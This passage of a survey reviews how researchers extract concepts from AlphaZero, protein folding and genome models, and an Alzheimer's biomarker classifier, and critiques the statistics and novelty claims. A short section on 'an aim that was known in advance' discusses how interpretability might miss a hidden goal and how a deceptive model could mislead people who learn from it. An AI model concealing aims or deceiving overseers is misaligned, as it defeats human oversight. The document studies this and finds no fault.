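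Schut and colleagues chose their layers by passing 17,184 positions through the network and counting the independent directions that the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's own games covered 8,269 directions and grandmasters' games covered 7,857. The raw positions do not explain this gap, because in them the human games covered slightly more directions, 730 to AlphaZero's 728. Schut and colleagues take the gap as evidence that machine-only knowledge exists, but the evidence is weak because a direction that appears only in AlphaZero's games might be useless.

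### Two filters

The first filter tests whether a concept is *teachable*. For each vector the researchers collect *prototypes*, which are other positions where the chosen line beats the inferior line along *v* after every move. They then need a student that plays chess but lacks the concept, and they use an earlier saved version of AlphaZero. The measure of what the student knows is how often its favourite move matches the teacher's over N prototypes:

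overlap = (1/N) Σₓ 1[argmax π_student(x) = argmax π_teacher(x)]

Here π(x) is a network's list of move probabilities for position x, argmax picks the most probable move, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The student is the latest version with an overlap below 0.2. It then trains on some of the prototypes to minimise

loss = Σₓ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. Finally the researchers measure the overlap again on prototypes that the student has not seen. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, a figure that the paper attaches to the requirement for a student with an overlap below 0.2.

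Students learned quickly from the remaining prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set, they matched the teacher as often as AlphaZero had after a further 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, even when tested on random positions. The students trained on prototypes had evidently learned something general about AlphaZero's play, in addition to whatever they learned about one concept.

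The second filter tests for *novelty*. The researchers take the activations from human games and find a set of directions h₁, h₂ and so on from which those activations can be rebuilt. They do the same for AlphaZero's games, which gives a₁, a₂ and so on. Then they try to rebuild the concept vector from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = min_β ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Each term is the squared error after choosing the best coefficients, β or γ. For example, take v = (3, 4) and k = 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is 16. If AlphaZero's direction is (0, 1), the best reconstruction is (0, 4) and the error is 9, so the novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000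 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A positive score means the vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it doesn't show that people lack the idea. Grandmasters may know a manoeuvre well but seldom play it because it is too risky against a human opponent, and it could still pass the filter.

The teachability filter measures agreement with AlphaZero's moves, and the novelty filter measures similarity to AlphaZero's games, so neither tests whether the concept is good chess. A harmless quirk of one training run, like the preference in the Ruy Lopez, could pass both.

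### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

One of the puzzles shows what passed the filters. On White's ninth move, a grandmaster chose to put a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had picked.

The only difference from the position that the grandmaster would have reached is that Black's pawn now stands on h6. Black is to move in both cases, so AlphaZero has no obvious gain. Provoking a pawn move like this is an old idea, but AlphaZero's line exploits it in an unusual way. Black castles, and an exchange of pieces on d4 leaves White's queen there. Black moves a knight to g4, after which a Black bishop can take the queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight. Black takes the queen, and White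 takes the bishop.

By the usual count, White has given up nine points of material for six and has no immediate attack. White just continues developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in the final position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. Without that pawn, White would have a lost position.

In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who worked on both puzzles missed both ideas, and described part of the second plan as "not natural".

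It is hard to say what the two positions have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but they warn that this may not capture it fully. They also looked for links between the vector and concepts people have already named, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Grandmasters already know to use tactics to improve their position, so any novelty must lie in when and how AlphaZero does it. The researchers expect this difficulty, since any verbal description will resemble ideas people can already express.

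### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through examples, as chess coaches do, so they didn't need to describe them. They recruited four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of ranked players, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

In the first phase, the players attempted puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles along with the lines AlphaZero calculated. In the third, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

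| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The journal version prints one player's final score as 7 of 15, but it also gives that player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16.

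These numbers are small, and five of the 11 extra solutions came from the player who started at zero and so could not have done worse. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on 8 concepts and fell on 2, for a total gain of 11, so the usual formula gives at least 0.32, however the gains were distributed.

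At 0.32, the result would still pass a conventional significance test, but by a much smaller margin, and only if one treats the 13 concepts, studied by four people, as independent. A cruder check ignores the size of the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, 8 or more of the 10 concepts that changed would rise about 5% of the time.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the sample size. By the third phase, each player had seen 12 to 16 of AlphaZero's answers, many of them moves that a strong human would not consider. A player could do better on the next batch just by distrusting natural moves. The researchers raise this possibility, which they call priming, but reply that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas anyway and are arguably harder to prime. That may be so, but these players were presumably looking for non-obvious ideas in the first phase too, and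 they missed three-quarters of the puzzles.

A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines for random positions from its games. Schut and colleagues ran this comparison on the student networks, and the prototypes improved play on unrelated positions as well. Something similar may have happened with the grandmasters. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess-teaching experiment with the kind of control that was missing, though its learners were easier to recruit in large numbers than world champions. They practised two basic tactics, forks and pins, and received no explanations, placebo explanations or useful ones.

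Another problem is using AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, because AlphaZero's preference alone cannot establish a claim about chess, such as which move is best. AlphaZero is strong enough that its moves are probably right, and the researchers had discarded pairs of lines that it valued about equally. But those values also come from AlphaZero, and the Ruy Lopez networks show that two copies can confidently disagree. The researchers could have checked the answers with a different strong engine.

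Also, the best move against perfect play can be a poor choice against a person. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero is trained to play optimally, while human players may exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy.

The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. They add that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that players may have overthought some of them. Outsiders can inspect the puzzles but cannot repeat the extraction, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The evidence supports the claim that four grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after studying examples, but it is much less certain that they learned 13 particular concepts.

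### Later work on chess engines

Researchers outside DeepMind can study Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke Leela's computation into sparse features, using variants of the sparse autoencoder that imitate what each layer does. They tested some of the features against hand-written chess rules. One feature is active on enemy pieces that a pawn can capture, and this matched the rule 97% of the time. Testing features against rules makes their interpretations much more reliable, but favours concepts that people already understand well enough to program.

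In the main example from Lin and colleagues, White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network, running without search, gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%. By changing features and watching the effect on the output, they traced the error to features that put too much weight on defensive duties connected with one of White's pawns. This is a finding about the model, and the error can be verified from the rules of chess. It is useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the network, but it adds nothing to human knowledge of chess.

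Press and Golubev instead explained engine moves without looking inside the engine. A language model proposes *motifs*, which are short programs that return true or false for a position, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material. The method keeps motifs that hold more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain why one move is better than another, it picks motifs that tend to hold after the better move and not after the weaker one.

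They then test each motif on unseen positions, including near misses that closely resemble the good positions but lack the advantage. The score is the lowest of the motif's accuracies on the good positions, positions that follow the weaker move, and near misses. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as the language model, the average score was 29.6%, compared with 3.1% when the same model simply proposed explanations. Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation blind and preferred the new method's in 59.9% of 232 judgements. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no real preference.

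Many of the motifs, such as having a pair of bishops, are textbook material. Unlike AlphaZero's concept vectors, they are written down, so anyone can test them on new positions. Press and Golubev do not claim that their motifs reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. A motif that predicts good positions is useful to someone learning chess even if the engine doesn't compute it, but such a motif would not explain how the engine works.

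### An aim that was known in advance

Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero's goals in a limited sense. They distinguish the final goal of a plan, which is to win or at least draw, from the intermediate goals that serve it, such as trapping a piece or gaining space, and they searched for the intermediate ones. The final goal is the same in every position, and they already knew it because AlphaZero's designers had trained it on the results of games.

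The study therefore could not show whether this kind of analysis would reveal an unknown aim. Suppose training had accidentally given AlphaZero a slight preference for keeping its knights, even when this made it lose games. The chosen lines would then tend to keep more knights than the inferior ones, and the method might well return a vector for that preference. The researchers would have had no reason to see the vector as a separate aim rather than another unfamiliar idea about how to win, and they might have taught it to a grandmaster.

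They could also have missed it altogether. The filters discard more than 98% of the candidates, and an overseer would have to know what the discarded ones contained.

Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, has since proposed a different way of learning from machines. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that people could learn superhuman concepts by talking with a language model that tracks what its user understands and adapts its teaching. They concede that this relies on the model's cooperation and is less suitable for high-stakes safety work in which the model might be deceptive.

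## Protein and genome models: what their internals contain

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Parts of it often coil into a helix. In a *hairpin*, the chain turns sharply and runs back alongside itself. Biologists have the sequences of billions of proteins but have studied few of them in a laboratory. A model that has found regularities in the sequences may therefore contain biology that nobody has described.

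A protein *language model* takes only amino acid sequences as input. Its developers hide about 15% of the amino acids and train it to predict them from the rest. Among these models, researchers have studied the internals of ESM-2 most often. Developers train a *folding model* on known structures to predict the position of each amino acid in space. One folding model, ESMFold, contains a version of ESM-2 and passes that model's activations to another network, the *folding trunk*, which computes the geometry. Because the trunk is a separate network, finding information in ESM-2 doesn't show that the trunk uses it.

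Before sparse autoencoders, there were already signs that language models learn some protein structure from sequences alone. Transformers use attention weights to move information between positions in a sequence. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63% of the strongest attention weights connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. The review notes that this is only a correlation.

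### Labelling the features of a sequence model

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters. Each layer represents each amino acid as 320 numbers, and each autoencoder rewrote these numbers using a dictionary of 10,240 features. To find out what the features respond to, Simon and Zou compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein annotations. The concepts include binding sites and *domains*, which are sections of a protein with a characteristic structure or function.

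They scored each match with a modified F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the amino acids activating the feature that carry the label. Recall is the share of labelled domains in which the feature is active at least once. The usual definition of recall counts amino acids instead, which gives low scores to features that activate on only a small part of a domain. One feature activates on just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision on the test proteins was perfect, but its ordinary recall was 0.011, for an F1 of about 0.02. Counting by domain raises both recall and F1 to 1. This is reasonable, but it means that a feature can match a whole domain while activating on only two of its amino acids.

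A match counted if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The second set was important because each layer has more than 4 million pairs of features and concepts, so some pairs would match by chance on one set. In the best layer, 2,548 features passed, covering 143 concepts. At most 46 individual neurons passed in any layer, covering 15 concepts.

The increase from 15 concepts to 143 is better evidence of superposition than the gap between 46 neurons and 2,548 features, which Simon and Zou take as strong evidence. Much of that gap comes from having 32 times as many features as neurons, since about 25% of features pass, compared with about 14% of neurons.

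They also shuffled the parameters of ESM-2 and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled network, a control that probes on Othello-GPT showed to be necessary. These autoencoders had no features that matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but they still had hundreds that respond to one kind of amino acid. A feature for one amino acid, such as cysteine, can therefore come from the input alone, but features for binding sites and domains depend on what ESM-2 learned.

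Simon and Zou also tested whether some features affect the model's predictions. Collagen, the protein in tendons and skin, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. They took a short sequence with one glycine and hid the amino acid three places after it. Then they turned up features that respond to this repeating pattern, changing them only at the visible glycine. This raised the probability the model gave to glycine at the hidden position, while turning up features that respond to any glycine did not. *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* steered the same small model towards producing zinc fingers, a more complex structure. For most features, however, the only evidence is that they match a label.

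### Protein families and shortcuts

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, studied a larger ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. Many of its features were each specific to one family of related proteins. One responded strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of enzymes, and only marginally to similar helices elsewhere. The model seems to recognise which family a protein belongs to and use what is typical of that family. This fits earlier work suggesting that such models store common sequence patterns instead of learning the physics of proteins. If so, they are more likely to reveal undescribed motifs than general laws of folding.

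Adams and colleagues also trained linear probes on the features to predict properties such as where in the cell a protein ends up, then inspected the features with the largest weights. For proteins in the nucleus, these features often responded to nuclear localisation signals, short stretches of a protein that allow it to enter the nucleus. One kind of signal has two clusters of positively charged amino acids separated by a linker, and one feature responded to both clusters even though the linker's length varies.

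Biologists already knew about these signals. Adams and colleagues argue that if they hadn't, the probe would have given them a strong hypothesis to test. That seems right, although people recognise a signal in a list of sequences much more easily when they already know about it.

Some of the probes relied on shortcuts. The heat-stability probe depended mostly on how much of certain amino acids a protein contains. In an early layer, the top feature for predicting helices responded to proline, which often sits at the ends of helices because it disrupts them. The accuracy of these probes is therefore not evidence that the models represent stability or structure in a deeper way.

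*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) matched features to protein families and to terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. Gujral suggests in MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* that examining the internals of models could teach people new biology once the models are much more powerful.

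### A dictionary with a description for every feature

In May 2026, Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a much more powerful model. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reports that the release included a map of 6.8 billion proteins. The language model behind it, ESMC, has 6 billion parameters. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the main sparse autoencoder reads layer 60 and has a dictionary of 16,384 features, 64 of which are active for each amino acid. A pipeline of AI agents described every feature in words by matching it to known biology from protein databases.

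*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks these descriptions down by category, with 3,096 features for structural motifs, 2,984 for binding sites, 2,254 for domains and 1,189 for catalytic functions. The paper's 11 named categories cover all but 271 of the features.

This doesn't mean that 98% of the features match known annotations, because a language model asked to describe a feature will usually produce a description, and a pipeline built to map features onto known biology may give an unfamiliar feature the nearest familiar one. Swiss-Prot concepts labelled less than 20% of the features in InterPLM. Simon and Zou had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 features and then use its descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation between predicted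 and actual activations was 0.72. This is a meaningful test, but Claude also saw the proteins' Swiss-Prot information, so a description could predict well by naming a protein family without identifying what the feature responds to within it.

For dictionaries of the same size built on the same model, the share of features that seem to be explained ranges from under 20% to about 95%, depending on the test. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) trained their own autoencoders on the smallest ESM-2. They checked whether the local shape of the protein's backbone predicts where a feature is active, and compared the result with randomly shuffled activations. In the last layer, 94.5% of the features had a statistically significant association with local shape. But a typical feature is active on only about 1% of amino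 acids, so even a weak association can beat chance. Setlur and colleagues warn that significance doesn't measure how well an annotation predicts a feature.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the ESMC features help with a more practical task, sorting microbial enzymes into 161 known classes. A simple classifier that used only which features were active correctly classified 78.9% of 974 test enzymes, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp, the standard tool for finding similar sequences. A classifier that also used how strongly the features were active reached 85.6%. BLASTp found no match for 123 of the enzymes, and for 62.1% of these the correct class was among the first classifier's top five predictions. The features evidently carry information about function that this kind of sequence comparison misses, but the test covered only classes that biologists had already defined.

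### Missing annotations and unexplained features

Features that match nothing in a database are the interesting ones for knowledge extraction. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 curators had catalogued only about 350 short functional motifs in the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, which leaves plenty of room for discovery. A feature can point to a missing label if it matches a known label almost perfectly but also activates on a few proteins without it, or if it activates consistently on something that has no label.

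Simon and Zou report three cases of the former. One feature activates on a single position in the Nudix box, a short motif. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in another database, InterPro, which listed a Nudix motif for it. Another feature activated on a protein with no label for a domain called peptidase S1, and InterPro again listed the domain. Both findings are probably true, but they were not new, because InterPro already had them. Neither involved a laboratory experiment.

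In the remaining, more ambitious case, a feature responds to a group of bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of the enzymes that activate it have no annotated binding sites, but one does, and its sites are right next to the positions where the feature is active. Simon and Zou used this to suggest where the other enzymes bind magnesium and UDP-GlcNAc, a sugar-carrying molecule. They say that confirming these sites would take further work.

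Adams and colleagues found a feature without a label that helps predict which proteins end up in membranes. It responds mainly to long runs of the amino acid alanine, which have no relevant function that they know of. They suggest that the cause could be a bias in the training data, a fault in the autoencoder or in ESM-2, or an undiscovered mechanism. They also tried to predict which human proteins hamster cells can produce, a practical problem in making drugs. The feature that best predicted failure responds to a site that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They speculate that such proteins disrupt the host cell's metabolism, but did not test this.

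Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, studied nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The model's features associated with heat stability picked out disulfide bonds and other known stabilising factors, along with some amino acids whose role nobody had characterised and which could be tested by experiment.

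*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with data from laboratory experiments in which biologists made many mutations in a protein and measured how well each mutant worked. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a feature, the more function the protein had lost. Because the researchers had not used these measurements to train the autoencoders, the result is good evidence that the features track something relevant to how real proteins work, but it covers only features that matched known annotations.

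Hu and colleagues report a far larger number, 169,859 possible enzymes that await laboratory study. They found these candidates by searching the domain annotations of poorly understood proteins for words associated with enzymes, not by using the ESMC features. Biohub's own work may also contain stronger cases. Latent Space, a podcast that covered the release, mentions using the dictionary to find novel features that predict unknown biology, but its introduction to the episode leaves the details to the recording.

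### How folding models choose between a helix and a hairpin

*Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) studies three folding models: ESMFold; OpenFold, which reimplements DeepMind's AlphaFold2; and Boltz-1, which resembles AlphaFold 3. OpenFold and Boltz-1 also receive sequences of related proteins as input. All three models have a trunk of 48 blocks that repeatedly update two sets of activations. The *sequence representation* has one vector for each amino acid, and the *pairwise representation* has a vector *zᵢⱼ* for every pair of amino acids *i* and *j*. A final module turns the results into coordinates.

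The researchers used activation patching to find where a model determines a protein's shape. They took a *donor* protein with a hairpin and a *target* protein with helices, and patched the donor's activations for the hairpin, a region of 15 to 20 amino acids, into the matching region of the target. They also did the reverse, patching helices into hairpin proteins. In about 10,000 trials that patched both representations in every block, about 40% of the outputs had the donor's shape in the patched region. For comparison, they replaced the target's amino acids with the donor's in ESMFold, which produced hairpins less often than patching the trunk did.

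The researchers then patched one block at a time in the roughly 4,000 successful pairs. In ESMFold and OpenFold, patching the sequence representation worked best in the early blocks, while patching the pairwise representation worked in later ones. Including the unsuccessful pairs lowered the success rates but did not change which blocks worked. In Boltz-1, pairwise patches worked from block 3 to the end, but sequence patches succeeded in only 15% of cases, or 7% after the researchers excluded poor-quality structures.

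Something must carry the donor's information from one representation to the other. To follow it, Lu and colleagues measured how far the patched pairwise state had moved from the target's towards the donor's:

α = (z_patched − z_target)·(z_donor − z_target) / ‖z_donor − z_target‖²

α is 0 if the state has not moved in the donor's direction and 1 if it has moved all the way. For example, with a target at (0, 0), a donor at (4, 0) and a patched state at (3, 5), α is 12/16, or 0.75. The 5 doesn't affect α because it is at right angles to the line from target to donor, so a high α doesn't mean the patched state is the same as the donor.

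When researchers patched the donor's sequence representation into the first block, the pairwise representation moved towards the donor's within about ten blocks. Freezing the pathway from the sequence representation to the pairwise one during those blocks prevented this shift. In later blocks, information flows mostly from the pairwise representation to the sequence one.

### Charge and distance

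The early blocks seem to pass on chemical information. Lu and colleagues computed a charge direction as the difference between the average sequence activations of positively and negatively charged amino acids. They then used it to steer two neighbouring helices in helical proteins towards opposite charges, without changing the input amino acids. This made some of the targets fold into hairpins in all three models, mainly when the steering was applied in the early blocks.

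The controls make this more convincing. When the researchers gave both strands of an existing hairpin in ESMFold the same charge, the strands moved about 10 Å (a billionth of a metre) further apart. Random directions of matching size had weaker effects than the charge direction. Another direction represents how strongly an amino acid avoids water. Steering it on opposite faces of a helix increased the exposure of the originally water-avoiding face by 43 percentage points in ESMFold, 39 in OpenFold and 24 in Boltz-1.

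In the later blocks, the pairwise representation contains an approximate map of distances. The researchers trained a linear probe in each block to predict the distance between two amino acids:

d̂ᵢⱼ = w·zᵢⱼ + b

The probe's R², the share of the variation in distance that it explains, was low in the first block and reached about 0.9 in the late blocks of all three models. Because the probe is linear, subtracting some of *w* from *zᵢⱼ* lowers the distance it predicts. Doing this for pairs of amino acids that would face each other in a hairpin brought them closer together in the predicted structure and produced hairpins, especially when done in the middle and late blocks. The models therefore use the distance map, as Othello-GPT uses its internal board.

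### What the models have in common

The three models also represent these pairs in similar ways. Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map, essentially a rescaling and a rotation, from each model's pairwise representation to ESMFold's. In the later blocks, the map accounted for about 90% of the variation for OpenFold and 75% for Boltz-1. They then patched the translated activations into ESMFold. At the best block, hairpins from ESMFold itself transferred about 22% of the time, compared with about 15% for OpenFold and 10% for Boltz-1. When they instead fed one model's finished pairwise state into another model's final module, 65–78% of the hairpins were preserved.

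Two copies of AlphaZero strongly preferred different replies in the same chess opening, so what a model learns can depend on its training run. A representation that appears in three separately designed models is unlikely to be an accident of one run. It could still be a shared mistake, because all three learned largely from the same public collection of protein structures.

Lu and colleagues ask whether these models have learned the physical principles of folding. Their experiments show that the models use internal signals for charge, water avoidance and distance. This is a new and well-supported finding about the models but not about proteins, since chemists already knew that opposite charges attract and that such attractions can stabilise hairpins. A successful patch makes the prediction less accurate for the target protein, which actually folds into a helix. The researchers also say that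 their quality checks don't establish that the patched structures would be stable in an experiment.

Some proteins change shape when their surroundings become more acidic, including one that influenza viruses use to enter cells. To study these changes, researchers could steer a protein model's charge features, see which changes of shape it predicts, and compare these with measured structures and mutations.

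### Named features in the folding trunk

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders on the language model inside ESMFold. In October 2026, Liu, Fan and colleagues did the same for ESMFold's trunk in *Structure, Not Sequence*. They trained separate autoencoders on the sequence and pairwise representations at five of the 48 blocks, and a language model labelled 8,567 features. Of the pairwise features, 91% concerned geometry, such as contact between distant parts of the chain.

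To see what the trunk contributes, they trained a probe on the language model's final layer and then added the trunk's features.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC, language model only | AUROC with trunk features |
|---|---|---|
| Two amino acids are in contact | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Neighbouring strands continue side by side | 0.644 | 0.853 |
| Two strands run in the same direction | 0.873 | 0.959 |
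| Amino acid binds a metal | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| Amino acid is in an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Amino acid is buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

Randomly reassigning the trunk features among the examples changed the scores by at most 0.010. The trunk therefore helps a great deal with relations between amino acids and very little with properties of single ones. The language model must contain at least some of the contact information, because the trunk computes the contacts from that model's activations. The trunk puts this information into a form that a simple probe can read.

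Liu and colleagues also used the features to annotate new proteins. A feature for disulfide bonds, which link two cysteines, flagged 1,121 cysteines in 201 proteins that had no functional-site labels. For 594 of them (53%), another cysteine was close enough to bond in the predicted structure. These are candidates for missing annotations. A measured structure would be a much better test than a predicted one, which could share the feature's errors if it comes from the same kind of model.

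Finally, the researchers traced which features influence which others, and about 73% of the links agreed with textbook biochemistry. One link that disagreed ran from a feature for glycine and histidine to a feature for pairs of bonded cysteines, although neither glycine nor histidine can form such a bond. A link like this might come from a quirk of the model, a wrong label, an error in the tracing or unknown biology. Because of that last possibility, agreement with textbooks is an awkward test for a method meant to go beyond them. This uncertainty matters less to someone auditing ESMFold, because a strange link is worth investigating whichever explanation is right.

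### Evo 2 and the genome

Evo 2, the genome model that Goodfire gave as its leading example, reads DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it to predict the next letter in about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. To judge a mutation, they compared the probability that the model gives to the DNA with and without it:

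score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

A very negative score means the mutation makes the sequence look unusual, often because evolution has removed similar changes. These scores helped distinguish harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, although the model was not trained on which variants cause disease. The score doesn't show why a variant is harmful. It can also miss mutations that cause illness only late in life, because they may have little effect on reproduction and evolution would then do little to remove them.

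Brixi, Durrant and colleagues worked with Goodfire to train a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2. Some of its features mark the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. Others respond to sites where proteins attach to DNA to control genes, or to DNA that codes for helices in proteins. Another responds to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and to the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store as part of their CRISPR defences. These features show that Evo 2 learned an impressive amount from DNA alone, but biologists already knew about everything they respond to.

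### How much of this is new biology

Most of the results are rediscoveries of known biology. They include thousands of features from ESM-2, the nuclear localisation signals, the charge and distance directions, and the main features of Evo 2. These results are less varied than the raw counts suggest, since the 2,548 matching features in InterPLM's best layer cover only 143 concepts. They are still valuable, because if a method couldn't recover known biology, its new findings would deserve little trust.

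Researchers have found fewer new facts about the models, but the evidence for these is the strongest. ESM-2 has many features specific to protein families, and folding models move information from sequence to geometry in a similar order. Researchers can test such claims by changing activations and rerunning the network thousands of times. These facts also matter to people who rely on the predictions. For instance, a biologist who knows that a stability probe mostly counts amino acids has reason to distrust it on a protein with an unusual composition.

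These studies have established almost no new facts about biology. The Nudix and peptidase labels were missing from one database but present in another. The sugar-enzyme binding sites, the runs of alanine, the nanobody positions and the flagged cysteines are hypotheses, and none of the studies reports a laboratory test confirming any of them. This is partly because researchers mostly judge features by how well they match existing annotations, which rewards finding what people already know.

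The hypotheses also differ in how easy they would be to test. The binding-site predictions are the most promising because they specify both the molecule and the positions. A laboratory could change those amino acids and test whether the enzyme still binds the molecule. The runs of alanine are much harder to follow up because nobody has yet proposed what they do.

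## Turning what a model uses into a hypothesis that can be tested without it

The protein studies produced hypotheses that nobody has yet tested in a laboratory. In medicine, mathematics, chemistry and astrophysics, some researchers have worked out what drives a model's predictions and expressed it as something that makes sense without the model, such as a measurement, a formula or a chemical structure. They then tested it on new patients, with a mathematical proof or on living bacteria, because a test that relied on the model wouldn't reveal the model's mistakes.

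A short list of features is not yet a hypothesis that can be tested without the model. Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that reads molecules as text. A logistic regression needed 19 of 6,144 sparse autoencoder features to predict whether a molecule is toxic about as accurately as it did with 213 of the model's 768 neurons. But applying those 19 features to a new molecule still requires running the model. Another feature responded to three compounds that act on opioid receptors, although one looks quite different from the other two. The structure they share also occurs in 247 other molecules, so it can't fully explain the feature's response. To get a testable hypothesis, someone would have to say what else the three have in common, or find an unstudied compound that activates the feature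 and measure whether it binds to opioid receptors.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, many of them from dying cells. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on human DNA, including its *methylation*. Methylation is the pattern of chemical tags that helps control which genes a cell uses. The company then trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. The training samples came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease. The two groups were similar in age and sex.

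Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes how researchers looked for what this classifier relies on. Probes on Pleiades' last layer could read a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but recovered less about where in the genome it came from. Because this showed only that the information was present, not that the classifier used it, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used *gradient attribution*, which estimates how much the output would change if each feature's activation changed slightly. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

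Fragment length might matter because DNA in a cell winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. A fragment from a single spool is about 147 letters long, or 167 with the DNA that links it to the next one. Fragment lengths therefore carry information about how a cell packed its DNA and how it died. In Pleiades' activations, fragments of increasing length lie along a U-shaped curve, and Goodfire reports that some biologically important lengths stand out in how sharply the curve bends there. The report is inconsistent about length 167, which it describes as a point of minimum curvature in one place and as a peak in another.

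The next step was to state the finding without Pleiades. The researchers computed seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. For each person, they replaced every value with its rank among the 354 regions. If the handling of a sample made the average fragment ten letters longer in every region, the ranks of the averages would stay the same. They then repeated a selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 measures that it chose at least 90 times. A logistic regression combined them:

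log-odds of Alzheimer's = b₀ + b₁r₁ + … + b₁₁r₁₁

where each *r* is a rank and each *b* is a fitted weight. Anyone who has sequenced the DNA can compute this without a neural network.

The researchers tested the regression on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, which differed in age, diagnostic method and possibly sample handling. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to other kinds of measure.

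| Measures in the regression | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
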